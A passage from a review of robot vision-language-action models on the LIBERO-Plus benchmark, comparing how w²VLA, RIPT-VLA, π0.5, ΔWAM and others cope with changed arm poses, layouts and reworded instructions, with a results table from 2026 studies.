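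The evidence for the design is weaker on LIBERO-Plus. When the arm pose changed, w²VLA's success fell 29 points, from 88.6% to 59.9%. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute this relatively good result to the separation of task and arm, but two versions of OTTER, which mixes everything in a single sequence, lost 24 and 30 points. π0.5 lost only 20, and its large and varied training data may help with unfamiliar poses as much as a special structure does.

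Rewording had no effect on w²VLA, because a separate planner turned every version of a sentence into the same two-part command. This helps the user, but the score measures the whole system, including the planner. If the planner turned a sentence into the wrong command, the arm would still carry it out.

Object placement remains a weakness. With new layouts, success fell to 67.3%, even though the simulator gave w²VLA the objects' exact locations. It often failed to adapt its movement to the moved target. Tsagkas and colleagues supplied the locations because the frozen model could not recognise LIBERO's crude objects, such as the "cream cheese", which is a plain blue box. They describe the LIBERO scores as an upper bound, since the real arm had to find the objects without the simulator's help.

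### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Reinforcement learning might help with positions that no demonstration covers. RIPT-VLA can be compared directly with OpenVLA-OFT, because it starts from that model and adds a stage of reinforcement learning. The robot makes several attempts from the same start and receives a reward only for success. Training then makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. If the attempts all succeed or all fail, the program discards them, because they don't show which actions were better.

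In Fei and colleagues' tests, this extra stage made no useful difference. RIPT-VLA succeeded in 36.7% of attempts with new arm poses, and OpenVLA-OFT in 37.2%. The success rates were 76.5% and 77.1% with new layouts, and 80.1% and 81.5% with reworded instructions.

One reason may be that the imitator had little left to learn on the original tasks. If a policy succeeds 97% of the time and makes eight attempts from each start, about 78% of these groups of eight contain no failures and so provide no learning signal. The reward also can't correct a habit of ignoring the instruction if doing the usual task in each scene is always rewarded.

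This comparison is too narrow to show that reinforcement learning cannot help. It covers one method and one base model, and the extra practice stayed close to tasks the model had already learned. A more informative experiment would train both methods on the same varied arm poses, with several instructions for each scene, and compare them on new combinations.

### Results from 2026

Newer models perform much better with unfamiliar arm poses. The table compares several of them with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark's official rules allow training only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. The figures for π0.5 come from Tsagkas and colleagues, who took them from another study. The results for the models ΔWAM and ABot-M0 come from *ΔWAM* (2026) and *RoboSeed* (2026).

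| Model | All changes | Arm pose | Layout | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 69.6% | 31.9% | 74.2% | 79.5% |
| w²VLA, with exact object locations | 69.7% | 59.9% | 67.3% | 88.6% |
| ABot-M0 | 80.0% | 60.8% | – | 83.9% |
| π0.5 | 84.6% | 76.6% | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| ΔWAM | 87.8% | 96.2% | 58.4% | 91.2% |

The best of the ten models in Fei and colleagues' first comparison succeeded in half of the attempts with a new arm pose, while ΔWAM succeeded in almost all of them. Small differences between papers are less meaningful, because the scores they report for the same model can differ by a few points. For instance, *VLA-Δ* (2026) reports 82.6% for π0.5 on reworded instructions, about 4 points below the figure in the table. ΔWAM's gain of 46 points over the earlier best result is far too large to come from such discrepancies.

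Methods that handle changed arm poses better do not always handle changed layouts better. ΔWAM did worse than OpenVLA-OFT when the layout changed. *StellaVLA* (2026), which adds a structured demonstration to the model's input, improved success by 14.7 points for changed arm poses but by only 0.1 for changed layouts. The demonstration still shows the right steps when the arm starts elsewhere, but its spatial relations no longer match the scene once the objects move.

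The high scores for wording are harder to interpret. *RoboSeed* cautions that its result does not demonstrate an understanding of all language variations, and the same caution applies to ΔWAM's 91.2%. The robot usually completes its task when the user rewords the request, but the score does not measure whether the robot would pick up the tomato sauce in a scene where it had always picked up the soup.
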